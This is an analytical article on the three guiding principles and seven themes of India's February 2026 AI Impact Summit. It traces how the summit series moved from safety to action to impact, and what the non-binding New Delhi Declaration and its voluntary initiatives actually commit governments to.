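# People, Planet and Progress: the three sutras of India's 2026 AI Impact Summit

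## What the three sutras are and what each one means

The India AI Impact Summit was an international meeting on artificial intelligence held in New Delhi from 16 to 20 February 2026. India's Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology (MeitY) organised it at the Bharat Mandapam convention complex under the IndiaAI Mission, the government's national AI programme. It was the fourth in a series of AI summits that began at Bletchley Park in Britain in 2023, and the first in the Global South (the developing countries of Africa, Asia and Latin America). Governments at the summit endorsed the non-binding New Delhi Declaration.

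The organisers first planned a two-day summit on 19 and 20 February. By January the programme had grown to five days, according to *India-AI Impact Summit 2026* (2026), a briefing from the government's Press Information Bureau. The programme included a trade exhibition with an expected 300 exhibitors from 30 countries, a research symposium and a plenary for heads of government.

The organisers built the summit's framework in three layers, each with a Sanskrit name. At the top was a mantra, "A Time for Impact". Below it were three sutras, or guiding principles: People, Planet and Progress. Below those were seven chakras, the summit's themes, each with its own intergovernmental working group. Government publicity used both the mantra and a separate Sanskrit motto, which IndiaAI's *The Impact Agenda* translates as "welfare for all, happiness for all".

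The fullest account of the sutras is IndiaAI's *India-AI Impact Summit 2026 Background Note*, which dates from 2025. MeitY ran the summit preparations through IndiaAI, a division of the Digital India Corporation.

### When the names appeared

Prime Minister Narendra Modi announced the summit in Paris in February 2025. The government then asked the public for help with its themes, focus areas and deliverables. MyGov's *Public Consultation* (2025), on the state's website for citizen participation, ran from 6 to 30 June and displays 645 submissions. The invitation did not use the words "sutra" or "chakra", but it gave the summit's aims as "inclusive growth, social development, and a healthier planet". These are recognisably Progress, People and Planet, so the government had the rough content of all three sutras before it received any submissions.

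The names were public by 18 September 2025, when MeitY unveiled the summit's logo. NeGD, the ministry's e-governance division, listed the three sutras and seven chakras in its account of the event, which appears to be the earliest dated official use of the names. The background note is undated, but it probably comes from the same period because its chakra names match the September list, not the longer names used later.

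It is hard to establish whether the consultation shaped any of this. Some submissions resemble what followed. Contributors asked for "green AI" and for AI in local languages. The Future of Privacy Forum, a non-profit organisation, proposed a theme on safe and trusted AI through privacy-enhancing technologies, and a chakra called Safe and Trusted AI later included those technologies in its description. But the IndiaAI Mission has a pillar with the same name, which more simply explains the label. The organisers' background note does not credit any theme to a submission. The consultation may have influenced the detail of the chakras, but it is unlikely to have produced the sutras.

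### The definitions, and how they changed

The most important official wordings here are the paragraph-length definitions in the background note and the one-line definitions in the Press Information Bureau's *Seven Chakras of the India–AI Impact Summit 2026* (2026). The latter is a briefing dated 8 February, eight days before the summit opened.

**People.** In the 2025 version, AI must serve humanity "in all its diversity", respect cultural identities, preserve dignity and leave no one behind. IndiaAI then broke this into three tasks. The first is human development in a world with AI. The second is inclusion, which the organisers described as systems that are multilingual, gender-equitable, accessible and suited to their cultural context. The third is "robust frameworks for safe and trusted AI deployment". The closing sentence of the definition also mentioned safety.

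The February line on the People sutra describes AI that "safeguards rights, enhances access to services, builds trust" and spreads its benefits equitably. It drops the word "safety" and the earlier references to language, gender and culture. It also adds rights, while the earlier definition mentioned only dignity. That is a gain on paper, because a person can invoke a right against a ministry or a company.

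The summit did not drop safety, despite the missing word. IndiaAI's *About the Summit*, on the summit's website, has a middle-length version of the same sutra that still mentions "safety, trust, and shared benefit". The February briefing itself has a section on the Safe and Trusted AI chakra, with plans for an AI safety institute. Whoever shortened the sutra from a paragraph to a line had to leave words out, and the choice shows which ones they thought the line didn't need.

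**Planet.** The 2025 definition gives governments and companies a "dual imperative" to make AI itself use fewer resources and to use AI for climate resilience, environmental protection and "breakthrough scientific discoveries". It also includes an odd sentence about AI expanding the ways people interpret and influence the biological systems that sustain humanity, which sounds closer to biotechnology than to conservation.

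By February the definition of Planet had narrowed to energy-efficient systems, responsible use of resources, and applications that support climate action and environmental resilience. It no longer included science and biology, which were also missing from the website's version. The narrower definition is closer to what most people would expect from a principle called Planet, but it left the summit's Science chakra without a sutra it obviously belonged to.

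**Progress.** The definition of Progress changed more than that of People, though the change is easier to miss. In 2025 IndiaAI defined Progress as the equitable distribution of AI's benefits, in line with global development priorities, together with higher productivity and inclusive growth. To achieve this, it aimed to bridge the AI divide by "democratizing access to critical AI resources", namely datasets, computing infrastructure and advanced models. The organisers also named healthcare, education, governance and agriculture as sectors where AI should speed up development.

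That is a redistributive principle, because it proposes giving others access to particular things that a few countries and companies hold. The February version promises "inclusive economic and technological advancement through innovation, capacity building" and the use of AI for productivity, growth and development. Capacity building usually means training and institutional support, which a country can receive without getting any chips. The line does not mention datasets, computing power or models, and equitable benefits have moved to People. As with safety, the substance survived one level down, in a chakra on sharing AI resources, but anyone who read about the sutras only in the February briefing would think Progress was a principle about growth.

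### From three sutras to seven chakras

The organisers never published a chart matching the seven chakras to the three sutras. IndiaAI wrote only that the sutras would "permeate" the summit's deliberations through the chakras, so any assignment of a chakra to a sutra is an inference.

The inference is fairly safe for the 2025 text, because the three tasks under People correspond to the first three chakras on the organisers' list, in the same order. The next two chakras match the two halves of Planet, and the last two match the sharing of resources and the development of key sectors under Progress. The table shows these matches. The list of co-chairs comes from *India Prepares for February 2026 AI Impact Summit*, an analysis by MP-IDSA, a New Delhi think tank funded by India's defence ministry. An Indian official or academic led each group.

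| Sutra (inferred) | Matching idea in the 2025 definition | Chakra in 2025 | Later name | Co-chairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | Human development | Human Capital | Same | Philippines, Rwanda |
| People | Inclusive systems | Inclusion | Inclusion for Social Empowerment | Switzerland, Nigeria |
| People | Safe and trusted deployment | Safe and Trusted AI | Same | Brazil, Japan |
| Planet | Resource efficiency | Resilience | Resilience, Innovation and Efficiency | France |
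| Planet | Scientific discovery | Science | Same | Canada, Singapore |
| Progress | Access to AI resources | Democratizing AI Resources | Same | Egypt, Kenya |
| Progress | Development across sectors | Social Good | AI for Economic Growth and Social Good | Netherlands, Indonesia |

The same exercise works less well with the February definitions. Nothing in them corresponds to science, and only "capacity building" corresponds to the sharing of resources. Two of the three new names introduced the language of innovation and growth, and the Progress sutra moved in the same direction.

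The chakras also give the sutras some content. Safety in the People sutra, for example, was mostly about who has the means to check AI systems, even in its fuller 2025 form. IndiaAI subtitled the Safe and Trusted AI chakra "Technology-Led Governance for All" and described a problem of unequal access to oversight tools: algorithmic audits, automated bias detection, testing before deployment, and machine unlearning (making a trained model forget particular data). If only rich countries have such tools, the organisers argued, AI governance will split into two tiers. They were also wary of relying solely on regulation, which they thought might stifle innovation. The description doesn't mention AI-assisted weapons or humans losing control of AI systems, the two worries behind the Bletchley meeting.

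Planet changed in a similar way. The organisers presented AI's energy use largely as a barrier for countries whose weak infrastructure keeps them from making full use of power-hungry models. This made efficiency a way to widen access and gave emissions less attention. In February the Press Information Bureau went further. Its list of "measurable outcomes" in efficient AI, under the Resilience, Innovation and Efficiency chakra, included no figure for energy saved. The first item was the projected growth of India's data infrastructure from about 960 megawatts to 9.2 gigawatts by 2030, a more than ninefold increase in capacity.

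### One chatbot, three sutras

Kisan e-Mitra is a voice-based chatbot that helps Indian farmers with PM-Kisan Samman Nidhi, a government income support scheme. It works in 11 regional languages. The Press Information Bureau reported in February that the chatbot handled over 20,000 queries a day and had answered more than 9.5 million in all.

Kisan e-Mitra, a chatbot for a farm payment scheme, could fit under any of the three sutras. The February briefing lists it under the Inclusion chakra, which points to People. That makes sense, because a farmer who cannot read an English form can ask a question aloud in her own language. The background note lists agriculture and governance among the sectors under Progress, and the chatbot belongs to both. The Press Information Bureau's January briefing, which sorted India's uses of AI by sutra, put agriculture under Planet because of crop prediction,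 precision farming and drones. It includes Kisan e-Mitra among the agricultural tools, as a source of local farming information.

Planet is the weakest of the three claims. Helping a farmer collect a payment has no obvious benefit for the climate, so the claim depends on the chatbot also giving advice that saves water or fertiliser. Neither briefing contains evidence of this. The People and Progress claims are sound, and there is no need to choose between them.

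The confusion goes beyond one chatbot. In 2025 the organisers listed healthcare, education, agriculture and governance under Progress, but the January briefing moved healthcare and education to People and agriculture to Planet, leaving only governance in place. The sutras make more sense as aims than as categories, since a single project can serve several aims at once. But almost any useful application of AI will serve at least one aim this broad, so saying that a project "falls under" a sutra gives very little information about it.

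### India's other sutras

The summit's three sutras are different from the seven principles, also called sutras, in MeitY's *India AI Governance Guidelines* (2025), published in November. A committee of the Reserve Bank of India, the central bank, first drew up those seven for the use of AI in finance. The committee wanted trust to underlie everything else, people to come before technology, and innovation to take priority over restraint. It also wanted fair and equitable treatment, accountability, and systems designed to be understandable from the start. The seventh principle covers safety, resilience and sustainability.

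The committee submitted its report on 13 August 2025, and MeitY then reworked the principles for all sectors, according to Chambers and Partners' *MeitY Unveils India’s Approach Towards Regulating Artificial Intelligence*.

People, Planet and Progress are aims for cooperation between governments, while the seven sutras are more specific rules of conduct for those who build, deploy or regulate AI inside India. For example, "Innovation over Restraint" normally puts one good ahead of another, which none of the summit's sutras does. The title of the seventh sutra also includes safety, which is missing from February's one-line People sutra.

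The summit's seven chakras, or themes, are easy to confuse with the Guidelines' seven principles. MP-IDSA seems to have done so when it reported that the Guidelines "explicitly adhere to the seven Chakras".

### Where the phrase comes from

Most of the phrase "People, Planet and Progress" was already familiar. "People, planet, profit" has been a slogan of corporate responsibility since the 1990s, when the British business writer John Elkington argued that firms should account for their social and environmental results alongside their earnings. The United Nations' 2030 Agenda, which was adopted in 2015 and contains the Sustainable Development Goals, opens with five headings: people, planet, prosperity, peace and partnership. The statement from the February 2025 Paris AI summit, which India co-chaired, is titled *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and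 the Planet*.

The organisers gave no origin for the phrase in the background note, and its resemblance to these earlier uses does not establish that they borrowed it. There are hints that they did. The People sutra's promise that no one will be left behind echoes the best-known pledge of the 2030 Agenda, and the organisers referred repeatedly to development goals. Paris is the nearest source in time and has two of the three words. But the alliteration of "people" and "planet" is now common, and the drafters could have arrived at it without drawing on a particular text.

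Only the third word varies. Elkington's "profit" refers to a firm's earnings, and the UN's "prosperity" to living standards. "Progress" is vaguer than both, and its meaning shifted easily from shared computing power in 2025 to productivity and growth in 2026.

### The argument over Sanskrit

IndiaAI, an organiser of the summit, described sutra as a Sanskrit term for guiding principles or "essential threads that weave together wisdom and action", and chakras as centres of focused energy and action. MP-IDSA wrote that in Indian traditions a sutra is a short aphorism that condenses wisdom into a guide for living, and that the chakras are the body's seven energy centres, which must be in harmony for a person to be well. It called the terms "culturally rooted and globally resonant" and said they move the debate about AI towards a language of coherence.

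Apar Gupta (2026), in *India’s ‘AI Impact Summit’ Promises Little More Than Spectacle*, called the choice of Sanskrit deliberate and tied it to "a politics of cultural majoritarianism" that narrows the distance between government communication and Hindu scripture. Gupta is a lawyer and the founding director of the Internet Freedom Foundation, an Indian digital-rights group. He quoted Vinayak Savarkar, the leading ideologue of the Hindu right, who praised Sanskrit as a sacred and perfect language that strengthens national solidarity. Gupta argued that under the present government, Sanskrit phrasing has become standard in technology policy, where religious invocation often replaces evidence or constitutional reasoning. He saw this as part of a wider project of digital authoritarianism.

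Sanskrit labels have indeed become a habit in Indian AI policy. The central bank's committee had its sutras a month before the summit's logo launch, and MeitY adopted them in November. The claim about motive is harder to support. Savarkar's views are evidence of what Sanskrit has meant to one political movement, but not of what the officials who named the summit's themes had in mind. The objection also rests on too narrow a history of the words, since Buddhists and Jains have sutras as well as Hindus, and the classic Sanskrit grammar is written in them.

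The government also used "chakra" in a second, more civic sense. The summit's logo, which officials picked from 599 entries in a public contest, features the Ashoka Chakra, the wheel on India's national flag. The Press Information Bureau's *India-AI Impact Summit 2026 Logo Unites Ethics, Heritage, and Modern AI Vision* (2025) describes the wheel as a symbol of ethical governance, justice and constitutional values. It differs from the energy centres that MP-IDSA described, and is a national symbol for Indian citizens of every religion.

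The official explanations don't fully answer Gupta's point, though. They explain what "sutra" means, but not why a government with 22 official languages to choose from keeps choosing Sanskrit. The question has some force because the summit's own first principle, in its 2025 wording, calls for respect for cultural identities "in all its diversity". Gupta's charge of majoritarian intent is unproved, but the organisers never gave a reason for the choice that would rule it out.

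## How the summit series moved from safety to action to impact

"Impact" was the third theme to appear in the name of a summit in the series. Britain called the first meeting the AI Safety Summit, and France called the third the AI Action Summit. The second, the AI Seoul Summit, had no theme in its name.

### Bletchley Park, November 2023

Britain convened the first summit to find "next steps for the safe development of frontier AI", according to the UK government's *Chair's Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023). Frontier AI meant the most capable general-purpose models of the day. In *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), 28 countries and the European Union agreed that these models could do "serious, even catastrophic, harm", either through misuse or because their developers failed to control them. The United States, China and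 India all joined the declaration, but Russia was not represented at the summit.

The declaration also included goals that would have suited New Delhi, such as bridging the digital divide, helping developing countries build AI capacity and advancing the United Nations' development goals. But the signatories' agenda for joint work had only two items, both about safety: a shared scientific understanding of the risks and national policies to deal with them.

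On the second day, a smaller group discussed testing. It included ten countries, the EU and ten companies, among them OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, but not China or India, according to the UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023). The group agreed that states should lead tests of new models before release, Singh, Bharadwaj and colleagues write in *For People, Planet, and Progress* (2026), a collection of essays from the think tank Carnegie India. Britain and the United States set up AI safety institutes for this purpose. By late 2024, the two institutes had jointly assessed OpenAI's o1 and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet before release, according to Tech Policy Press' *AI Safety Met the Guillotine in Paris. Good Riddance*.

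### Seoul, May 2024

South Korea and Britain co-hosted the second summit. The Korean president, Yoon Suk-yeol, opened it by proposing safety, innovation and inclusiveness as the values that should govern AI, as MLex reported in *AI Seoul Summit participants adopt Seoul Declaration* (2024). The leaders called all three "inter-related goals" in the *Seoul Declaration for safe, innovative and inclusive AI* (2024), and also promised to promote linguistic and gender diversity and environmentally sustainable AI. Those promises are close to parts of the People and Planet sutras, which India unveiled sixteen months later.

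The practical results were still about safety. Sixteen AI companies signed the voluntary Frontier AI Safety Commitments. Governments agreed to link their safety institutes in a network that would share information about models' capabilities and risks. The UK government announced that the network would also monitor "AI harms and safety incidents".

Ten countries and the EU signed the declaration, the same ten that had joined the testing group at Bletchley. Singh and colleagues list India, China and Brazil among the "notable omissions", though that does not mean they refused to sign. The declaration was a statement by the leaders who took part in one session, and a wider group of 27 countries and the EU signed a ministerial statement the next day, according to Australia's Department of Industry in *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024).

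### Paris, February 2025

By July 2024, France had decided to drop the word "safety". Anne Bouverot, President Emmanuel Macron's special envoy for AI, explained why that month in a podcast interview with the Washington AI Network (2024). She said "safety" tends to focus attention on risks and keeps people from being "on the front foot". "Action" was meant to show that governments were "not just meeting to meet". After two summits of voluntary commitments, she wanted concrete steps, above all in what she called public interest AI, which meant helping countries in Africa, Latin America and Southeast Asia get computing power, data and training.

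The French background text, reproduced by IEU Monitoring (2025), put adoption first, opening with the question of how to "massively develop" AI technologies and uses in all countries. Safety became part of "Trust in AI", one of five themes alongside public interest AI, the future of work, innovation and culture, and global governance. *France's AI Action Summit*, Laura Caroli's analysis for the Washington think tank CSIS, took "action" to mean simply "AI adoption".

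More than 1,000 people from over 100 countries attended, and France announced €109 billion of investment in its AI sector. In the joint statement, governments agreed to launch a platform and incubator for public interest AI and a network of observatories to study AI's effect on jobs. A separate Coalition for Sustainable AI took up the environmental theme. Caroli thought the concrete measures in the statement "comparatively few". Some European officials told CSIS they were considering asking for an end to the summits.

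One omission sits badly with the title. The companies that had signed up in Seoul had promised to publish their safety frameworks in time for Paris, and Bouverot had said that France would take stock of what they had agreed. But the French programme left out the companies' follow-up, according to *We Need to Avert an AI Safety Winter*, a commentary from the British defence think tank RUSI. At a summit about moving from promises to action, this was the obvious place to check whether anyone had acted. Organisations that wanted to discuss the frameworks did so in hotels around Paris, as RUSI reported in *What Comes After the Paris AI Summit?*

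China signed the statement, but the United States and Britain declined, for nearly opposite reasons. A British spokesperson said it lacked "practical clarity on global governance" and did not address the harder questions of national security. The Americans reportedly disliked its emphasis on multilateralism, inclusivity, diversity and the environment.

### New Delhi, February 2026

India instead gave priority to whether AI reaches the people and countries that do not build it. Singh and colleagues describe this as a shift from developing models to diffusion, the spread of AI into everyday use.

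Besides the declaration, the summit produced the New Delhi Frontier AI Impact Commitments, which thirteen companies signed. Like the Seoul commitments, they are voluntary and involve disclosure. The companies promised to publish anonymised data on how people use their systems, whereas the Seoul signatories had promised to publish how they would manage dangerous capabilities. The New Delhi commitments also include better testing of the systems in underrepresented languages and cultures.

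Britain and the United States endorsed the declaration this time, as did China and Russia. Nigeria, which had co-chaired one of the working groups, is not on the list of endorsers, though it may not have refused to endorse.

### Counting the word "safety"

Singh and colleagues counted 15 references to "AI safety" in the Bletchley summit text, 14 in Seoul's, 6 in Paris's and none in New Delhi's. These numbers depend on what one counts, so the table sets three of Carnegie's figures beside a recount of the official texts. The recount covers only the body of each declaration, without titles, annexes or lists of countries. Its count of "risk" includes "risks" and "risk-based".

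| Declaration | Singh and colleagues' count | "Safety" | "Safe" | Exact phrase "AI safety" | "Risk" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley | 15 | 12 | 3 | 4 | 18 |
| Seoul | 14 | 8 | 4 | 7 | 4 |
| New Delhi | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Carnegie's count of 15 for Bletchley matches the combined total for "safe" and "safety", not the total for the phrase "AI safety". The same method gives 12 for Seoul. Adding "safe" in the title and the word "safeguards" brings Seoul's total to 14, but then Bletchley's title should count too. IISD's *Paris Summit Launches Coalition for Sustainable AI* (2025) reports that the Paris signatories still wanted AI to be "safe, secure, trustworthy", so the count of six for Paris does not mean that safety had vanished as an aim.

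The date of the shift away from safety depends on the term used to measure it. Counting "risk" puts the change in 2024, because the word is much rarer in the Seoul text than in the Bletchley one, even allowing for the Seoul text being only about half as long. But the exact phrase "AI safety" appears more often in the Seoul text despite its shorter length, which supports a date of 2025 instead.

The zero for New Delhi is more solid because it holds for every version of the count. It also looks deliberate. The working group on the subject was called Safe and Trusted AI, but the matching part of the declaration, as published by India's Ministry of External Affairs (2026), is headed "Secure and Trusted AI".

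A count does not show who that was, or why. It also gives the same weight to the name "AI Safety Summit" as to a commitment to test models. And it leaves out what governments do under other labels, which matters a good deal here because by 2026 the British and American safety institutes were both working under new names.

Carnegie's signatory counts also need care. Its table counts nine countries for Seoul but names ten, and the accompanying essay leaves out South Korea, the co-host. For Paris, the table gives 58 countries and the essay 57. IISD also counts 58, plus the EU and the African Union Commission, while CSIS gives a total of 61 countries and blocs. For New Delhi, Carnegie's table lists 92 countries plus the EU and a UN agricultural fund, but the official list has 92 entries including the EU and the fund, so the number of countries is 90. The broad pattern still holds, with few signatories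 in Seoul and far more in New Delhi.

### How much of the shift was India's doing

Most of the move away from safety happened before India became chair. Leaders at the Seoul summit placed innovation and inclusion alongside safety in May 2024, and France had renamed the next summit by July. Rob Reich, a political theorist at Stanford, said in Stanford HAI's *AI Action Summit in Paris Highlights a Shifting Policy Landscape* (2025) that Paris "heralded a major shift" from risk and safety to opportunity.

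In the best-known moment of that shift, US Vice President JD Vance told the Paris audience that he had not come to talk about AI safety but "to talk about AI opportunity" (Roll Call transcript, *JD Vance Addresses the AI Action Summit in Paris*, 2025). His speech cannot explain the French agenda, because Bouverot had described it before Donald Trump won the 2024 election. Vance welcomed a "deregulatory flavor" that he already noticed in the conference's conversations. The speech mattered more for later summits, because it showed future hosts that the United States would not automatically sign a text the others agreed on. India may well have drafted with that in mind, though this is an inference. The reported American objections in Paris were to parts of the text other than the word "safety".

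Three days after the Paris summit closed, Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. The UK government's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change* said the new name reflected a focus on weapons, cyberattacks and crime, and that the institute would not work on bias or freedom of speech. Peter Kyle, the technology secretary, said that the institute's work "won't change". That was slightly overstated, given the exclusions, but the older concern about AI systems themselves did survive. Later that month a minister told Parliament that dangers might come "from the models themselves" as well as from people misusing them (Parallel Parliament, 2025).

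The United States followed in June, when the US Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025) announced that the country's AI Safety Institute would become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The center would evaluate "demonstrable risks" such as cybersecurity and biological and chemical weapons, Broadband Breakfast reported in *AI Safety Institute Renamed Center for AI Standards and Innovation* (2025). That phrase leaves less room for dangers nobody has yet observed, which were a large part of the Bletchley agenda. When the drafters in New Delhi replaced "safe" with "secure", they were using vocabulary that London had adopted a year earlier.

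Singh and colleagues describe how the European Commission proposed amendments to the AI Act, the EU's main AI law, in November 2025 to centralise oversight and cut bureaucracy. India had already published its sutras by September, so the proposals could not have prompted them, but they do suggest that Europe and India were moving in the same direction.

India had co-chaired the Paris summit, so it did not come late to a finished agenda. The first paragraph of the Paris statement, in the copy published by the Prime Minister of Canada (2025), already includes the aim "to bridge digital divides". It is unclear how much of that emphasis came from Indian negotiators and how much from Bouverot's plans.

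### What India added

India's clearest contribution was to organise the agenda around access. The gap between rich and poor countries was one of several concerns in Seoul, and in Paris it fell mainly under one of five themes. In its background note, IndiaAI made the "Global AI Divide" the main problem and identified a version of it in almost every chakra. It described AI in science as a matter of uneven access to tools and research partners, and AI's effect on work as hardest for economies that cannot retrain people. It presented even safety and energy use in terms of this divide.

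The second contribution was the word "impact". The organisers saw a "fundamental gap" between high-level commitments and "the reality on the ground", and wanted the summit to shift attention from "high-level political statements" to "demonstrable impact". Bouverot had made much the same complaint about voluntary commitments in 2024, but the test of success had since changed.

An action is something that a government or company does. Launching the Coalition for Sustainable AI was an action, whether or not the coalition ever saved any energy. An impact is a change for somebody else, such as a patient who gets an earlier diagnosis. Showing an impact requires comparing conditions before and after, and establishing that AI made the difference. Impact is therefore a more demanding standard than action, and a summit can fail to meet it even if every participant does what they promised.

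In the background note, the organisers call for "concrete, measurable impact" but set no baselines, targets or dates. Under several of the chakras they promise "frameworks" and "platforms", which are actions in the sense used at the Paris summit rather than impacts. The Global AI Impact Commons, introduced later, comes closest to a method for measuring impact. It is an online collection of AI projects that records each one's outcomes, partners and costs in a standard format.

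In practice, impact was often measured by use. In New Delhi, the companies promised to publish data on how people use AI, and the Indian government reported how many queries its farm payment chatbot had answered. Usage figures matter because a tool that nobody uses cannot help anyone, but they do not show how many of the chatbot's users got their farm payments sooner.

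## What the sutras became in the Declaration and in practice

The New Delhi Declaration has fewer than a thousand words before its list of endorsers. The drafters arranged it by chakra and mentioned the sutras only in the last sentence, where governments look forward to "concrete actions for the three Sutras". The words "people", "planet" and "progress" appear nowhere in the text that India's Ministry of External Affairs (2026) published, so readers could not tell from the Declaration alone what the three sutras were.

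### What survived of each definition

The table sets the Declaration beside the one-line definitions in the Press Information Bureau's briefing of 8 February.

| Sutra | Kept from the February definition | Missing | What the drafters wrote instead |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | Access to services, trust | Rights, "human-centric", "equitable" | Benefits "shared by humanity" |
| Planet | Energy efficiency, concern for resources | Climate, environment, "sustainable" | Resilient AI systems and infrastructure |
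| Progress | Innovation, growth, development | "Inclusive", productivity, capacity building | Affordable access to AI resources, skills |

Of the three sutras, People lost the most. The Declaration contains neither "rights" nor "safety", and uses "secure" instead of the latter. Brookings' *Takeaways from the India AI Impact Summit* argues that safety still played a part, citing the phrase "secure, trustworthy and robust AI". That is partly right, since a robust system keeps working under strain or attack. But the Secure and Trusted AI section contains nothing about dangerous capabilities or harm to particular groups.

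The Declaration also dropped the word "inclusion". The chakra called Inclusion for Social Empowerment became "Access for Social Empowerment". Its main product, the Alliance for Advancing Inclusion Through AI, seems to appear only as an unnamed "voluntary and collaborative platform", although the drafters gave most of the other initiatives their full titles. The Americans had reportedly objected to the language of inclusivity and diversity in Paris, so the drafters may have avoided the word to secure an American signature, though this is an inference from the wording.

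Under Planet, governments acknowledged AI's growing demands on energy and natural resources and stressed the need for efficient systems. They named wider access and local innovation as benefits but did not mention lower emissions. The Declaration also uses "resilience" to describe AI systems, whereas in February the word described the environment.

Progress fared best of the three sutras in the Declaration, which restored access to AI resources, a topic the February line had left out, and put it first. The preamble lists the chakras in roughly the organisers' original order, beginning with human capital, but the body begins with the two Progress chakras and ends with energy efficiency. This change in order does not necessarily reflect their importance.

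Some accounts describe the Declaration more favourably than its text supports. Nolan (2026), in *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration*, lists ethical safeguards and transparency among the Declaration's ambitions, and Singh and colleagues describe it as centred on "voluntary, inclusive, and ethical AI governance". The text uses the word "voluntary" ten times but never uses "ethical", "inclusive" or "transparency".

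### A text settled before the leaders met

The leaders in New Delhi had little to do with this wording. The Council of the EU's *AI Impact Summit Declaration* (2026), a restricted working paper of 10 February, contains a draft marked "revised" that differs from the final text only in minor language corrections and the blanks left for the endorsers. Three days later the Council circulated the text for the European Commission to endorse, under the EU's procedure for non-binding instruments.

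So "secure" had replaced "safe" at least nine days before the leaders gathered. The Press Information Bureau's briefing, with its Safe and Trusted AI chakra and its promise to safeguard rights, came out two days before the date on the draft. The Indian government was explaining the sutras to the public in terms that had already been cut from its diplomatic text or soon would be. The draft is labeled "revised", which implies an earlier version that may have contained some of the missing words.

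The draft also helps to explain the Declaration's delay. Nolan reports that delegates expected it on Friday 20 February and that it came out late on Saturday. According to The Daily Tribune's *AI summit statement delayed to ‘maximise’ signatories*, the Indian government said it wanted more countries to sign. That is believable, since the wording had barely changed in eleven days.

### Who endorsed it, and what endorsing means

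Press reports give lower totals than the official 92 (90 countries, the EU and the UN's agricultural fund, IFAD), mostly because reporters counted at different times and counted different things. Khaleej Times' *Global summit calls for 'secure, trustworthy and robust AI'* (2026) gives 86 countries on 21 February. Free Press Journal's *Global AI Cooperation Strengthens As 91 Nations Endorse New Delhi Declaration* gives 88 endorsers for the same day. The two figures agree if the extra two endorsers are the EU and IFAD. Bangladesh, Costa Rica and Guatemala joined later, bringing the total to 91.

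These governments committed to little. "Non-binding" means that a government breaks no legal duty by ignoring the Declaration, and "voluntary" means that endorsing it does not enrol a country in any of the initiatives it describes. The governments only "take note of" most of those initiatives, a phrase that in the UN General Assembly implies neither approval nor disapproval. The summit was not a UN meeting, but every country on the list is a UN member, and its government would know the usage.

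The Declaration uses more supportive language in two places, where governments "recognize" the development of the Trusted AI Commons and recognize that the principles on resilient and efficient AI "would guide us". Neither passage requires anyone to spend money, report on anything or meet a deadline.

The separate endorsements show how much the distinction matters. *From Dialogue to Deployment* (Kulkarni, 2026), an approving article in the nationalist weekly *Organiser*, gives numbers for several of the outputs. *India AI Summit*, a commentary from the Kerala think tank CPPR, adds others.

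| Output | Wording in the Declaration | Separate endorsers |
|---|---|---|
| Principles for skilling and reskilling | "take note of" | 24 countries and organisations |
| Alliance for Advancing Inclusion Through AI | "take note of", apparently, without its name | 20 countries and UNICEF |
| Trusted AI Commons | "recognize" | 22 countries and UNICEF |
| Principles on resilient and efficient AI | "recognize" | 22 countries |
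| Charter for the Democratic Diffusion of AI | "take note of" | 22 countries |

About a quarter of the governments that endorsed the Declaration's general language went on to endorse any given substantive part of it. Singh and colleagues count 25 countries and international organisations for the Charter, possibly including bodies that the other two sources left out.

### People: skills and the Trusted AI Commons

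The skilling principles are guidance for governments whose workers will need retraining. The Human Capital group's organisers produced the accompanying Equitable AI Transitions Playbook with the International Labour Organization, the UN's labour agency. Neither the principles nor the playbook entitles workers to retraining or requires employers to provide it.

The Trusted AI Commons has more structure. CPPR describes it as an open repository of evaluation tools, benchmarks, auditing instruments, methods for reducing bias, and frameworks for red-teaming (deliberately attacking a system to find its faults). Anyone may use it, but its designers had mainly poorer countries in mind. India hosts a small secretariat, an informal steering group is to meet twice a year, and volunteers supply the contents. Endorsers accept no compliance duties or liability. CPPR gives the example of a government in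 Nigeria or Tanzania that wants to test an AI system for fairness before buying it, and could use the repository's benchmarks because it lacks the means to build its own.

The United States did not endorse the Commons. Nigeria is missing from the Declaration's list but endorsed the Commons, so an objection to the summit is a less likely reason for its absence.

The Trusted AI Commons is very probably a new name for the AI Safety Commons that officials had planned before the summit, though the organisers do not appear to have announced the change. NewKerala's *India's AI Safety Push* quotes plans for an "AI Safety Commons for the Global South" with shared datasets, benchmarks and governance resources. Singh and colleagues also report that the Safe and Trusted AI working group proposed an AI Safety Commons, a global repository for testing and evaluation. The Trusted AI Commons came from the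 same working group and has much the same contents, and only the Trusted AI Commons appears in IndiaAI's *Key Outcomes*, the official list of documents. If the two are the same project, the organisers kept the tools for checking AI systems and dropped only the word "safety".

Two words missing from the Declaration appear in other summit papers, which the endorsing governments did not have to mention. IndiaAI's list includes a document on AI and child safety and another on AI and climate. Kulkarni attributes the climate recommendations to one of five expert groups that worked alongside the governments' working groups.

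### Planet: efficiency by consent

The Voluntary Guiding Principles on Resilient, Innovative, and Efficient AI encourage "resource-conscious" and "energy-efficient" systems. According to Singh and colleagues, they also support developing efficiency metrics, specifically for energy and water. India endorsed the principles, and one of the Carnegie essays treats this as an international commitment to a normative standard. That is a strong description of a voluntary text without targets, but common metrics would be useful because companies and governments now publish water and power figures that nobody can compare.

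The Declaration describes a companion playbook on infrastructure as a "reference resource". India also launched a Resilient AI Challenge with France and UNESCO to promote frugal AI, according to NeGD's *‘Ask Our Experts’ Showcases Key Outcomes of India AI Impact Summit 2026* (2026). A challenge can reward efficiency, but it doesn't limit the resources that models use.

### Progress: the Charter and the Impact Commons

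The Charter for the Democratic Diffusion of AI is the summit outcome closest to the 2025 definition of Progress. NeGD describes its purpose as wider access to computing resources, datasets and AI models, which the organisers had earlier proposed to democratise. The Declaration describes the Charter as a framework to "promote access", subject to national laws, and does not commit any country with chips to share them.

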